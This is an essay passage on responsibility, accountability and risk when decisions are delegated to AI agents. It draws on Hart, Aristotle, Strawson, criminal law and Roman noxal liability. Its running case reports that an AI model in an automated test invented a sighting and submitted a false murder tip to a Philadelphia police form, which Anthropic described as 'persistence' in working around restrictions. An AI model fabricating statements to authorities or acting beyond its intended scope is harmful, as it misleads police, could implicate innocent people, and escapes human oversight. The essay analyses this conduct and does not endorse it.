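# Responsibility, accountability and risk when decisions are delegated to machines

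## What do responsibility, accountability and risk mean?

Delegation means letting another person or a machine make a decision without coming back for approval. Shipowners delegate to captains, and patients to surgeons. Over several centuries, lawyers and moral philosophers have worked out who must take care in such arrangements, who must explain what happened when something goes wrong, and who must pay for the damage. They have nearly always assumed that a human makes the decision. Companies and public bodies now also delegate to AI agents, which are AI systems that work on a task over many steps and act through software tools instead of only producing text. How much of the older thinking applies to these agents is an open question.

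"Responsibility", "accountability" and "risk" each have several established meanings, and two people who disagree about whether anyone is responsible for what a machine did may have different meanings in mind. A case from 2026 that did little damage illustrates how these meanings differ.

### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information from the public about unsolved killings. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The message described a made-up sighting of someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch.

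Nobody at Anthropic had asked for a false tip. The company was running an automated test in which the model invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. The model's instructions barred it from buying anything, opening or logging in to accounts, entering personal data, or sending anything destructive, but Anthropic later said they "did not rule out form submissions".

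Anthropic found the tip on September 28, told the police on October 7 and met them the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The warning came 81 days after the tip. As far as anyone has reported, no human knew what had happened for the first 72 days, and Anthropic then knew for nine days before it told the police. The tip had gone to spam, so it never reached the unit that would have vetted it. Officials did not explain why it went there, so it is hard to tell how much of the good outcome was due to design and how much to luck.

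Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), released on October 9, sorts incidents into four categories, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It described most of them as "persistence", a habit of working around a restriction instead of stopping, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported. The label fits the Philadelphia tip rather poorly, since the model had no instruction against submitting the form. Anthropic shut down the test process, added a validation step to future tests, and cut off internet access in all its internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

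The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". They said that although their own safeguards had limited the effect, it was no less serious for an AI system to present something it had invented as a statement from someone who knew about a homicide.

### Hart's sea captain

The question "Who was responsible?" can mean several things, because the word "responsible" has several ordinary meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with a story about a sea captain. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of the people on his ship. He spent his last voyage drunk and was responsible for the ship's loss. He was rumoured to be insane, but doctors found him responsible for his actions. He always insisted that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court held him responsible for his negligence, and a civil court held him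 responsible for the loss of life and property.

Hart sorted the uses into four senses. Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position. The captain had it from the moment he took command, drunk or sober, and would have had it even if nothing had gone wrong on the voyage. Causal responsibility is having brought an outcome about, whether or not one is to blame. A storm, a rotten plank or somebody's failure to act can be responsible in this sense. Liability responsibility, in its legal form, is being bound to pay for a harm, repair it or be punished for it. Hart also recognised a moral form, which is being open to blame. Capacity responsibility, which the doctors confirmed in the captain, is the ability to understand what law or morality requires, deliberate about it, and act on the decision.

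All four senses settle on one man, which is why the story reads so smoothly. The Philadelphia case does not work like that.

Claude has some causal responsibility because it composed the tip and sent it. So do the people who wrote the instructions and the people who set the test running, and the random selection of a police site was also a cause. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), which adapts Hart's scheme to AI systems, treats causal responsibility as the most general sense of responsibility and as a necessary condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability. That condition is somewhat too strict, because Hart allowed that one person may be liable for what another did, as an employer may be for an employee's wrong. Somebody or something must have caused the harm, but not necessarily the person who is liable for it.

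Role responsibility lies more with the company than with the model. Whoever sends an automated process onto the public web has a duty to consider how it might affect the people who run the sites. Anthropic was both the developer, which built the system, and the deployer, which put it to use, so it cannot pass that duty to a customer. Whether Claude also had a role is less clear. It had a task and a list of prohibitions, and on the published facts it broke none of them. One could say that it had a function but no duties, like a thermostat, though that comparison is somewhat too simple for a system that takes instructions in plain language and mostly follows them.

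Perhaps no one is legally liable for the tip. In Pennsylvania, a person commits an offence by pretending to give the police information about a crime while knowing that they have none, but no one at Anthropic is known to have been aware of the tip when it was sent. A civil claim usually requires a loss, and the tip may not have caused one, because it went to spam. The model can't be held liable, because tort law, the law of civil wrongs, treats AI systems as objects. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares their position with that of dogs, which can injure people but bear no legal responsibility for the injury.

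That leaves capacity. The engineers had the abilities Hart described, but they did not know there was anything to use them on. Whether the machine that produced the falsehood has those abilities is disputed. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* leaves capacity out of its scheme and assumes that people have it. That is reasonable for a scheme meant to divide responsibility among people, but it excludes the machine as a responsible party from the start.

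### Attributability and answerability

Hart's moral liability means being open to blame, and later philosophers have distinguished more than one element in it. In "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), Gary Watson separated attributability from accountability. An act is attributable to someone when it expresses what that person values and is prepared to stand for. This is enough to support judgements of character, such as that the act was cowardly, generous or shabby. A person is accountable, in Watson's sense, when others are entitled to expect something of that person and to respond with resentment or penalties if they do not get it.

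A choice can reflect badly on someone without making them accountable to others for it. If a gifted musician gives up music for a dull, safe job, a friend may rightly think the choice timid, but it is hardly the friend's business to hold the musician accountable for it. Watson also saw that accountability raises a question of fairness, because holding people accountable exposes them to treatment they would rather avoid, and that seems unfair unless they had a reasonable chance to avoid it. Calling someone's act cowardly does not obviously require that they had such a chance.

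David Shoemaker added a third notion, answerability, in "Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability" (2011) and developed it in *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015). A person is answerable for an action when others can fairly ask for her reasons for doing it rather than something else. Other philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, had in effect treated answerability and attributability as the same thing, because they thought an attitude belongs to a person just when she can fairly be asked to defend it. Shoemaker objected that some of the attitudes that are most a person's own rest on no reasons. A mother may go on loving a son who has done terrible things, even if she can say nothing in favour of that love and thinks she ought to stop. Her love still expresses who she is, even though she has no reasons to give for it.

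Shoemaker tied accountability to the regard a person shows for others, and to the anger we feel when slighted. Someone with psychopathic traits may weigh options and give reasons for a choice, and so be at least partly answerable, yet be unable to see other people's interests as mattering at all. Shoemaker doubted that anger at such a person is fitting in the usual way.

The tip would be attributable to Claude only if it expressed something Claude values. The text reads like a lie, but it also reads like what a system might produce when its task is to show how a form works, with a plausible sample in every box. One output isn't enough to tell which reading is right, and a pattern across many incidents would be better evidence. When Anthropic spoke of "persistence", it was describing a disposition, and character consists of dispositions, but many things have dispositions without valuing anything.

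Answerability is clearer for the people than for the model. If asked why it wrote the tip, Claude will give something in the form of a reason, but that may not describe what actually led to the act. People's explanations of their own acts are not always reliable either. The staff who wrote the instructions can fairly be asked why they forbade purchases but not form submissions, and they presumably have an answer. But that answer would only explain the instructions, and the police complaint was about a false statement, which nobody on the staff had made.

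### An actor and a forum

Political scientists use "accountability" in a more institutional sense. In "Analysing and Assessing Accountability" (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a now-standard definition of it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or, less formally, the press.

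Bovens described the relation in three stages. The actor first informs the forum about what it did, how and with what result. The two then debate it, with the forum asking for more information and challenging the explanation or the conduct itself. Finally, the forum reaches a judgement, and the actor may face consequences ranging from bad publicity to a fine or dismissal. The possibility of consequences matters to the definition. An organisation that posts its records online for anyone to read is transparent, but Bovens considered transparency useful to accountability and not enough for it, because no one in particular is entitled to ask questions and get answers.

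So philosophers and political scientists use the same word differently. For Watson and Shoemaker, accountability concerns whether demands and anger directed at somebody are fitting, and it can exist without an institution to express them. For Bovens, it is an arrangement that either exists or does not, and it can operate where nobody did wrong, as when a minister explains to parliament how the government handled a flood. From here on, "accountability" always has Bovens's sense, and the philosophers' topic is covered by two other terms, "moral responsibility" and "blameworthiness". Someone is morally responsible for an act when they are related to it in such a way that praise or blame for it can be fitting. Someone is blameworthy when they deserve blame for a wrong they did without justification or excuse. The conditions for blameworthiness need separate treatment.

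The Philadelphia case looks fairly good against Bovens's stages for the week of October 7. Anthropic informed the police, the two sides met, and the police gave a clear judgement. The consequences are less clear. The department publicly criticised the company and told it to strengthen its safeguards, but Anthropic itself made the concrete changes, such as the validation step and the suspension of internet access. These may well have been the right changes, but a company that chooses its own consequences is only weakly accountable to a forum.

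The larger weakness comes earlier, because a forum can only question conduct it knows about. Until October 7 the police had the tip in their own records but did not know there was anyone to question. Accountability depended on the actor noticing the incident and deciding to report it, which is why duties to report incidents have become such a large part of the legal debate.

### Risk, uncertainty and failure rates

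Both Hart's role responsibility and the duty of care behind it concern harm that has not happened yet, and for this one needs the idea of risk. Risk is the probability of a harm taken together with its severity. Safety engineers have long used this definition, and the drafters of the European Union's AI Act (2024) adopted it for AI systems. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them and add up the results:

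expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …

where each p is the probability of one possible harm and each s is its severity. A 1 in 100 chance of losing $1,000 and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of losing $10 million both come to an expected loss of $10. Most people would not treat them as equivalent, and for some purposes they would be right. Severity also resists measurement. What a false murder tip can do is send detectives after an innocent person, or give a family a false hope, and neither comes in dollars. It is safer to report the probability and the severity side by side than to trust the product.

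In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where the probability can be calculated, as with dice, or estimated from records, as an insurer does with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unlike earlier ones for either method, where there is no probability to report.

Not everyone accepts the distinction. Leonard Savage argued in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that a person whose choices are consistent acts as if they had a probability for everything, and that these probabilities can be inferred from the bets they would take. Daniel Ellsberg replied in 1961 with the example of an urn that holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".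 No single probability for black fits both preferences, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. Savage's defenders can call this a mistake, but if so it is a very persistent one, and the people who make it seem to be responding to a real difference between known and unknown odds.

The difference matters when the danger falls on somebody else. If I expose a stranger to a hazard and defend myself with a probability, the stranger may want to know where the number came from. Records are a decent answer, but my own degree of confidence is not, even if it would determine how I bet. On the day before the tip, there was no frequency from which to estimate the probability that Claude would send a falsehood to a police force, unless someone had counted what the model did with forms on earlier runs. Even then, the count would have been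 an unreliable guide to the next page, because the pages were chosen at random.

People also use "risk" for both an act and a failure rate, which are easy to confuse. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend takes a risk. This is a single act by someone who can see the bend, and other people can call it reckless, or reasonable if there was an ambulance to let through. A failure rate is a property of a system. Engineers find it by counting failures over many cases, and even things that can't take risks, such as a batch of light bulbs, have one.

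Suppose an agent submits a harmful form once in every 10,000 tasks, and a company runs it on 50,000 tasks. The expected number of harmful forms is five. If the tasks are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000, or about 99.3%. A harmful form is very unlikely on any given task but almost certain over the whole run, though the company can't know in advance which strangers it will affect.

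When a person decides to run the system, its failure rate becomes a risk that they are taking. They decide once, in advance, for the whole series of tasks. Calling a failure "a one in ten thousand accident" is therefore quite misleading about the decision, because those are the odds for a single task. If the person did not know the failure rate, they may have been negligent in not finding it out. Negligence is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken against a foreseeable risk.

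A low failure rate does not settle the question of responsibility. Suppose a human clerk sends out wrong forms twice as often as the agent. Replacing the clerk halves the number of errors, which is a serious argument for doing it. But a person harmed by one of the clerk's errors could ask the clerk about it, while a person harmed by one of the agent's errors has to look back to a general decision that someone made about a whole class of cases, perhaps months before.

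### Looking back and looking ahead

Blame and compensation are judgements about the past, while prevention is a duty for the future. Role responsibility belongs to both, since it defines what the captain must look after and is later the standard for judging how well he did it. Any of the other three can apply to a person without the others.

In 1978 Joel Feinberg described a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Hardly anyone would blame the hiker or doubt that the hiker owes the owner for the furniture. The driver on the blind bend who meets no oncoming car, by contrast, is to blame but has nobody to compensate. A duty to prevent harm can also fall on people who are not to blame and owe no compensation. Iris Marion Young argued in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that people who buy clothes from sweatshops share a duty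 to help change the system that produces them, even though they are not guilty of what happens in the factories. One can reject Young's conclusion about shoppers, who may have very little power over the matter, and still accept that the people who should fix a problem need not be the people who caused it.

The Philadelphia police made both sorts of statement. They called the delay "unacceptable", which is a verdict on the past. They also made a demand about the future, saying, as Fortune quoted them, that technology companies must "take all appropriate steps necessary" to keep false information away from law enforcement. That demand applies to an entire industry, most of which had nothing to do with the tip. Anthropic's new validation step goes some way to meet it, but has no bearing on the verdict about the delay. For that verdict, the nine days are easier to assess than the 72, because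 during the nine there were people who knew about the tip and chose when to call.

Anthropic also said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. This could prevent the behaviour whether or not the model understands what was wrong with the tip.

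## Why has responsibility been reserved for human beings?

If the doctors had found that Hart's sea captain lacked the capacity for responsibility, it would have made little sense to convict him or be angry at him. Philosophers have broken this capacity down into several conditions, and until recently almost none of them had machines in mind. They wanted to explain why we blame a sane adult but not a baby, a wolf, a sleepwalker or someone who is delusional. Machines were grouped with those we don't blame, usually without anyone arguing that they belonged there.

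### Force and ignorance

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle set out the two conditions for responsibility from which most later writers start. He observed that people praise and blame voluntary acts, and pardon or even pity involuntary ones. He held that an act is voluntary when it originates in the agent and the agent knows the particular circumstances. Philosophers now call these the control condition and the knowledge condition.

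Each condition has a matching excuse. Force excuses a person when something outside him causes the movement and he contributes nothing to it, as when the wind carries him off. A ship's master who throws cargo overboard in a storm acts under pressure rather than force. He would rather keep the cargo, but he decides to throw it, as any sensible person would. Aristotle called such acts mixed and thought them closer to voluntary than involuntary. He allowed pardon for someone who gives way to pressure that nobody could withstand, though he thought a person should die rather than do certain things. He did not count the pull of pleasure as force, because people do everything for the sake of something attractive, so all acts would then be forced.

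Aristotle thought that ignorance of the facts excuses, as when a man who wants to show how a catapult works fires it by accident, or someone gives a patient a drink to save him and it kills him. He thought that ignorance of right and wrong does not excuse, since every wicked person suffers from it. Ignorance that is the agent's own fault does not excuse either, and he noted that lawmakers doubled the penalties for drunken offenders because they could have avoided getting drunk. Hart's captain could not have excused himself by saying that he was too drunk to see the rocks.

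One of Aristotle's arguments for making blame depend on these two things concerns usefulness. Lawmakers punish to deter, and nobody tries to persuade people not to feel heat or hunger, because persuasion would change nothing. Another reason, which many later philosophers have found more important, is that a man blown into a bystander has done nothing that could deserve blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* (2001) points out that Aristotle's text leaves unclear whether blame is appropriate because the agent deserves it or because it is likely to improve the agent. Philosophers have disagreed about this ever since.

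The control and knowledge conditions do not confine responsibility to adult human beings. Aristotle said that children and animals act voluntarily. A wolf that bites starts the movement itself and presumably knows that it is biting. He thought it lacks choice, by which he meant a desire that results from deliberating about what is in one's power. The requirement of deliberation therefore does much more to exclude animals than the other two conditions do.

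### Guidance control

The phrase "having its origin in the agent" is vague. When a man obeys a hypnotist's suggestion, his own nerves and muscles produce the movement, yet few people would blame him. Determinism, the thesis that past events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, raises another problem. If determinism is true and responsibility requires that a person could have done otherwise, perhaps nobody is responsible for anything.

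Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. In his example, Jones is considering whether to do something that another man, Black, wants him to do. Black can interfere with Jones's thinking and will do so if Jones shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones goes ahead for his own reasons, and Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible. Critics asked how Black can know what Jones is about to do. If some earlier sign guarantees it, Jones's decision is determined, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If nothing guarantees it, Jones may have had an alternative after all. Frankfurt's defenders have built more elaborate versions of the example to avoid this dilemma, and the debate continues.

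John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built the best-known theory on this foundation in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), which holds that responsibility requires only "guidance control". *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment* (Garrath Williams, 2017) discusses one of their examples, in which a driver steers her car to the right without realising that something would have stopped it from going any other way. She had no alternative, but she is responsible for the turn because she guided the car.

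Guidance control requires that the mechanism that produces the act respond to reasons and be the agent's own. The mechanism is the process that leads to the act, such as ordinary deliberation. To test whether it responds to reasons, one keeps the process the same and imagines different reasons. Suppose a passenger had shouted that there was a cyclist on the right. The driver would have tried to steer left, even though the car would not have responded, so her deliberation passes. A driver who turns right under hypnosis would turn right whatever the passenger shouted, so that process fails. Jones's deliberation also passes. Because of Black, Jones would have acted the same way whatever reasons he had, but his deliberation, without interference, could have led him to act differently.

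Fischer and Ravizza could not require a mechanism to respond perfectly to every reason, because such a mechanism would never produce a wrong act. They required an understandable pattern, in which someone who accepts one reason as sufficient also accepts a stronger one. A driver who would brake for one pedestrian but not for two lacks this pattern. Some of the reasons must also be moral ones. They thought that people come to own a mechanism over time, by learning to see themselves as the source of effects in the world and as fair targets of other people's reactions. A process that a neuroscientist installed overnight would not count as the person's own, however rational it was.

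Williams is sceptical of theories that rest on fanciful examples, because people's intuitions about such cases differ. That is a fair complaint about Black, but it matters less for the hypnotised driver, whom almost everyone would excuse.

### Resentment and the objective attitude

Guidance control describes the person who acts, whereas P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment* starts from the people affected. If someone accidentally treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will not resent it in the same way. Similarly, we feel grateful to someone who meant to help us, but not to someone whose plans happened to benefit us. Strawson called these feelings reactive attitudes and saw them as responses to the quality of another person's will. They rest on a demand for a reasonable degree of goodwill. Indignation expresses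 the same demand on behalf of others, and we feel guilt when we fail to meet it ourselves.

Resentment can give way in two different situations. If we learn that the man did not see the hand, or that someone pushed him, we find that he showed no ill will on this occasion, but we still expect goodwill of him. If we learn that he is a small child or has lost touch with reality, we stop expecting goodwill of him, at least for the time being. Gary Watson later called the first an excuse and the second an exemption.

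When someone is exempt, we take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards them and see them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or forgiveness. We can fight or negotiate with such a person, but we cannot quarrel or reason with them. Strawson added that we can also take this attitude towards normal adults, for instance as a relief from the strains of a relationship, but that we cannot keep it up for long.

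Everyone in the Philadelphia case took the objective attitude towards Claude. Anthropic set about retraining it, and the police blamed the company.

Critics have asked whether Strawson made responsibility depend too heavily on what people happen to feel. If being responsible just means being a target of these attitudes, a community that resented the weather could not be mistaken. One can reply that resentment has its own standards. To resent something is to see it as having shown ill will or indifference, so resentment is misplaced where there was neither. Swearing at a jammed printer does not make it responsible for anything. R. Jay Wallace argued similarly in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994) that facts about responsibility depend on our practices, but that those practices are subject to a standard of fairness.

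### Understanding morality and feeling blame

Neither attitude fully suits young children. A parent who scolds a toddler is partly training the child and partly rehearsing a kind of exchange the child cannot yet fully take part in. Strawson described the treatment of children as a compromise that keeps shifting towards the way we treat adults.

The child gradually acquires moral competence, the ability to recognise moral considerations and respond to them. Susan Wolf showed in 1987 how this differs from control and knowledge of the facts. Her character JoJo is the son of a sadistic dictator and grows up to be just like his father. He knowingly imprisons and tortures people, and is happy to be the sort of man who does it. Wolf still thought it might be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing had left him unable to see that any of this was wrong, an excuse Aristotle is unlikely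 to have accepted.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Moral Responsibility*, sets out two ways philosophers have defended the condition. The first extends Watson's point about fairness, holding that it is unfair to blame people who could not have seen the reason to act differently. The second is that a person who cannot understand a norm cannot flout it. A toddler who pulls his sister's hair fails to respect her, but he does not show her the kind of disrespect that blame responds to.

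Williams argues that we can speak of animals' responses but not of their responsibility, because they cannot explain themselves in language. Intelligent animals return favours and retaliate against harm, but they cannot say what they did or why, or what they object to in the conduct of others. This reasoning does not easily apply to a system that produces explanations on request, regardless of how good those explanations are.

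Not everyone accepts that moral competence is necessary for responsibility. T. M. Scanlon and others argue that cruelty that expresses what a person thinks is blameworthy whether or not that person could have seen that it was wrong. Williams points out that, on Wolf's view, the people who behave worst, and whom we most need to hold responsible, may be the least responsible. Someone unmoved by every argument against racism may have a deep-seated vice rather than an excuse. It is also hard to tell a person who can't see a reason from one who won't. Williams suggests that the ability to see moral reasons may depend partly on other people's readiness to hold us to moral standards, and that many who behave decently in a decent society would not do so if its institutions collapsed. These are strong objections to excusing adults like JoJo, but they give little reason to blame toddlers or wolves.

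Some philosophers add that blame must be able to affect whoever bears it. In the milder form of this view, the person must be able to understand what the blame conveys. Watson thought of resentment as an early form of communication, which loses its point if the other party cannot understand it. Michael McKenna, in *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012), described a kind of conversation in which one person acts, another responds with blame, and the first replies, perhaps with an apology.

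The more demanding form requires an ability to suffer. Gideon Rosen argued in 2015 that resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer for what they did. Other philosophers define blameworthiness through guilt, which is painful. If they are right, it makes no sense to blame something that cannot feel anything. People also blame the dead, who can no longer feel anything, but defenders can answer that the dead, unlike a storm, were once able to feel guilt. A more serious difficulty is that the requirement depends on Rosen's description of resentment. Peter Graham holds that resentment involves only the thought that someone has violated a moral requirement of respect, which does not imply that the person can suffer.

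### Responsibility as a matter of incentives

An older and simpler theory makes most of these conditions unnecessary. Moritz Schlick, a logical positivist, argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking whom to punish or reward so that the punishment or reward works as a motive. He thought retaliation for past wrongs had no place in a cultivated society. J. J. C. Smart developed a similar view in 1961, on which blaming someone means judging their conduct to be bad and believing they would have refrained if given a motive to do so.

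The theory offers a simple explanation of Aristotle's excuses, because a threat cannot deter a man whom the wind is carrying or someone who has no idea that the drink is poisonous. It also avoids the problem of determinism, since incentives can work on people whose choices have causes. But it does not limit responsibility to human beings, since a dog that stops stealing food because it expects a scolding also meets Smart's test.

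Schlick's theory concerns motives, which influence a person's choices. A fine, for example, deters people because they can anticipate it. On this theory, a machine could be responsible if it behaved differently because it expected a penalty or reward. An engineer's ability to alter the machine would not be enough. Retraining a model after an incident changes what it will do next time, but brain surgery might also change how a violent man behaves, and nobody would call the surgery a way of holding him responsible.

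Wallace objected that Smart's account leaves out the attitude central to blame, which looks back at a wrong and is directed at the person who did it. Someone concerned only with good effects has to consider everyone the reaction might influence. In an extreme case, this could justify the authorities in treating a person they know to be innocent as guilty, if this would deter enough other people. Strawson accepted that blame helps to regulate behaviour, but wrote that "our practices do not merely exploit our natures, they express them."

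The two sides may be closer than this suggests. Victoria McGeer (2014) reads Strawson's position as "avowedly consequentialist", meaning that he too justified blame by its effects. Manuel Vargas proposes justifying the practice of blame as a whole by its good effects, on the grounds that it helps people become moral agents. Individual judgements within the practice would still depend on what somebody did, so the proposal does not permit blaming the innocent. I think Wallace's objection defeats Smart's theory as a description of what blame is, but usefulness may still explain why we have the practice.

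### The same conditions in criminal law

Criminal courts need rules that a jury can apply, and their rules follow the philosophers' conditions fairly closely. In *Responsibility without Consciousness*, a lecture in memory of Hart, Nicola Lacey (2016) traces Hart's account of capacity to Aristotle's two conditions.

Criminal law applies the control condition by requiring a voluntary act. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), on which many US states have drawn, does not count reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep or conduct under hypnosis as voluntary. The law applies the knowledge condition through mens rea, the mental element of a crime. Depending on the offence, prosecutors may have to prove that the defendant acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. A woman who takes a stranger's umbrella believing it is her own does not intend to steal. If she knows whose umbrella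 it is but has never heard that theft is a crime, she has no defence. This is roughly Aristotle's distinction between ignorance of the facts and ignorance of right and wrong.

The insanity defence works as an exemption. In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, who believed the Tories were persecuting him, shot and killed the prime minister's secretary. A jury acquitted him, and after a public outcry the English judges laid down a test. To qualify, a defendant must have had a disease of the mind that left them unable to know the nature and quality of the act, or to know that it was wrong. The second part, about knowing that the act was wrong, is close to a test of moral competence.

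Courts can convict people of negligence even if they never noticed the danger. Philosophers disagree about whether morality works the same way. Neil Levy holds that people must be conscious of the morally important facts, while Joseph Raz and George Sher allow responsibility for some lapses of memory and attention. Lacey argues that even Levy's view depends partly on what we think a person ought to have noticed, which psychology alone cannot tell us. They all take human consciousness for granted and ask which facts a person must have had in mind, so their debate does not establish whether something without experience could know a fact in the relevant sense.

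Lacey also shows that courts in 18th-century England relied on the character that defendants' conduct seemed to reveal and on their reputation in a fairly settled community, rather than on proof of their state of mind. A felony trial lasted about 20 minutes on average, and the courts mostly lacked the lawyers, law reports and appeals needed to argue about a state of mind. The means of proving mental states developed slowly between the late 18th and early 20th centuries. For much of the 19th century defendants could not give evidence at their own trials, so courts presumed that people intended the natural consequences of what they did.

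Lacey finds both ways of thinking in Wilkie Collins's novels. In *The Moonstone* (1868), Franklin Blake takes a diamond while sleepwalking under the influence of laudanum, and Collins does not hold him responsible. Lydia Gwilt in *Armadale* (1866) also takes laudanum, but Collins condemns her because he sees her character as incorrigibly bad. Lacey believes that judgements of character have been returning to criminal law since the start of this century. Alongside these two patterns there has been a third, in which people are liable simply for causing a harm or posing a risk.

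Lacey concludes that legal institutions construct responsibility for their own purposes rather than simply discovering it. If so, lawmakers have more freedom to extend it than a reader of Aristotle might suppose. An approach based on character might even be easier to apply to a machine than one based on intent, since engineers can collect a record of the machine's conduct. But Lacey writes about human defendants with ordinary capacities, and she explicitly excludes animals and companies. Her history shows courts changing which human features they judge, but not abandoning the assumption that the defendant is human.

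### Exclusion by definition and exclusion by fact

Some of the conditions exclude machines only because of their wording. The Model Penal Code defines an act as a bodily movement and a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, an organisation such as a company, so software is excluded whatever it can do. Legislatures could change those definitions, as they did when they brought companies within the criminal law. Strawson, too, wrote about the attitudes of "other human beings", but his argument would apply equally to anything whose goodwill or contempt towards us was real. The phrase reflects the cases he had in mind more than a considered view about what else might have a will.

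Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition excludes all machines on one reading but not on another. If a mechanism is an agent's own only when nobody else designed it, no machine can qualify, since people design all of them. But anyone who accepts this reading must explain why genes and upbringing, which people don't choose either, do not disqualify human beings. If ownership instead means coming to see oneself as a source of effects and as a fair target of other people's reactions, whether a machine qualifies depends on what it is like and how it came to be that way.

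Freedom raises a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists it as a common condition of responsibility, alongside a causal connection to the outcome and the ability to consider consequences. It also notes that engineers and philosophers use "autonomy" differently. Engineers call a system autonomous if it can carry out complex tasks for long periods without a human in the loop. Philosophers usually mean acting on one's own authentic thoughts and motives, which a system doesn't necessarily do just because it works unsupervised. Anyone who thinks that human beings could be responsible in a deterministic world, as Frankfurt, Strawson and Wallace all did, cannot argue that a machine isn't free because its program and inputs determine what it does.

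The remaining conditions exclude machines only if certain facts hold, and some are easier to investigate than others. Responsiveness to reasons may be easier to test in a machine than in a person, because an engineer can run the same model again with one reason changed, whereas nobody can put the driver back at the same junction with a passenger shouting. The knowledge condition is harder to test because people disagree about whether a model knows a fact if it states it correctly and acts on it. Moral competence is harder still, because tests can show that a system's decisions change when the moral considerations change, but the system might be imitating people who understand those considerations. Andreas Matthias later applied the control and knowledge conditions to the people who make and operate learning machines.

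Strawson's account requires a machine to have some attitude towards the people it affects, because resentment is a reaction to the quality of another's will. Watson's version of the blame condition requires the machine to understand a reproach. Rosen's version requires it to have the capacity to suffer, for which there is no agreed test.

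## When has the law held animals, things and companies answerable?

Courts have hanged pigs for murder and sold ships to pay for collisions, although neither pigs nor ships can understand a legal case. They also convict companies of crimes, which is harder to dismiss as a fiction. Looking at who bore the loss and what the people involved gained helps explain these exceptions to the rule that only humans are answerable.

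### Slaves and oxen in Rome

Under the Twelve Tables, the Roman code of 451 BC, the owner of an animal that had done damage had to either pay for the damage or hand over the animal. The same choice applied to wrongs by slaves and children. Lawyers call this noxal liability, from *noxa*, a Latin word for the wrongdoer. Book IV of the *Institutes*, a textbook that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, describes the later rules. If a slave stole or broke something, the victim sued the master, who could pay the award or give up the slave for good. Justinian's lawyers thought it unjust for a master to lose more than the slave himself because of the slave's wrong. By then Romans had stopped surrendering their children, a practice the lawyers considered inhuman.

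In Roman law, a claim for a slave's wrongdoing followed the slave. If the master sold him, the victim sued the buyer, and if the master freed him, the victim sued the freed man himself. The slave was capable of responsibility all along, and the lawyers openly called him the wrongdoer, but he could not be sued until he was free. The lawyers held that animals could not do wrong because they lacked reason, yet they gave victims the same remedy for harm done by an animal.

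Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. (1881), in *Early Forms of Liability*, argued that the Roman lawyers had invented their justification long after the rule. He thought the victim's family originally wanted revenge on the slave or animal that had done the harm, and the owner paid to buy it off. His best evidence is that the victim sued whoever owned the slave or animal at the time of the lawsuit. If the rule had been meant to punish the owner's carelessness, the defendant would have been whoever was in control when the harm happened. This is a good argument that fault was not the basis of the rule. His claim about revenge is more speculative, though he had parallels for it, such as the Athenian custom of casting stones and pieces of iron that had killed a man beyond the border.

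Liability depended on ownership, and a person stopped owning a wild animal when it escaped, so the victims of a runaway bear had nobody to sue. Roman magistrates partly dealt with this by forbidding people to keep bears, lions, boars or dogs near a public road, and making them pay if one hurt somebody.

### Animals on trial

In late medieval France, animals themselves were accused of crimes. MacGregor (2019), in *Criminalising Animals in Medieval France*, studied the receipts that officials filed after executing pigs, horses, bulls and a donkey for killing people, mostly children. In 1349 the prison at Pont-de-l'Arche in Normandy held a pig for 146 days at two deniers a day, the same rate it charged for a man suspected of stealing cloth. In 1386 a hangman travelled nearly 80 kilometres to execute a pig at Duesme. Officials bought hangmen new gloves for these executions, as they did for executions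 of humans. The scribes usually called the killing "murder", which meant a planned or hidden killing, rather than "homicide".

Animal trials were plainly not held to make money, since the local jurisdiction generally paid for them. In 1317 a man near Paris hid a horse that had killed someone. The judges made him pay a fine and the value of the horse, and still hanged an effigy of the horse. MacGregor suggests that the procedure gave a community a familiar way to respond to something horrifying, by treating a violent animal as a member of the community who had done wrong. The effigy fits that explanation well, but the receipts don't record what officials thought, and a scribe may have written "murder" because that was the usual word on the form.

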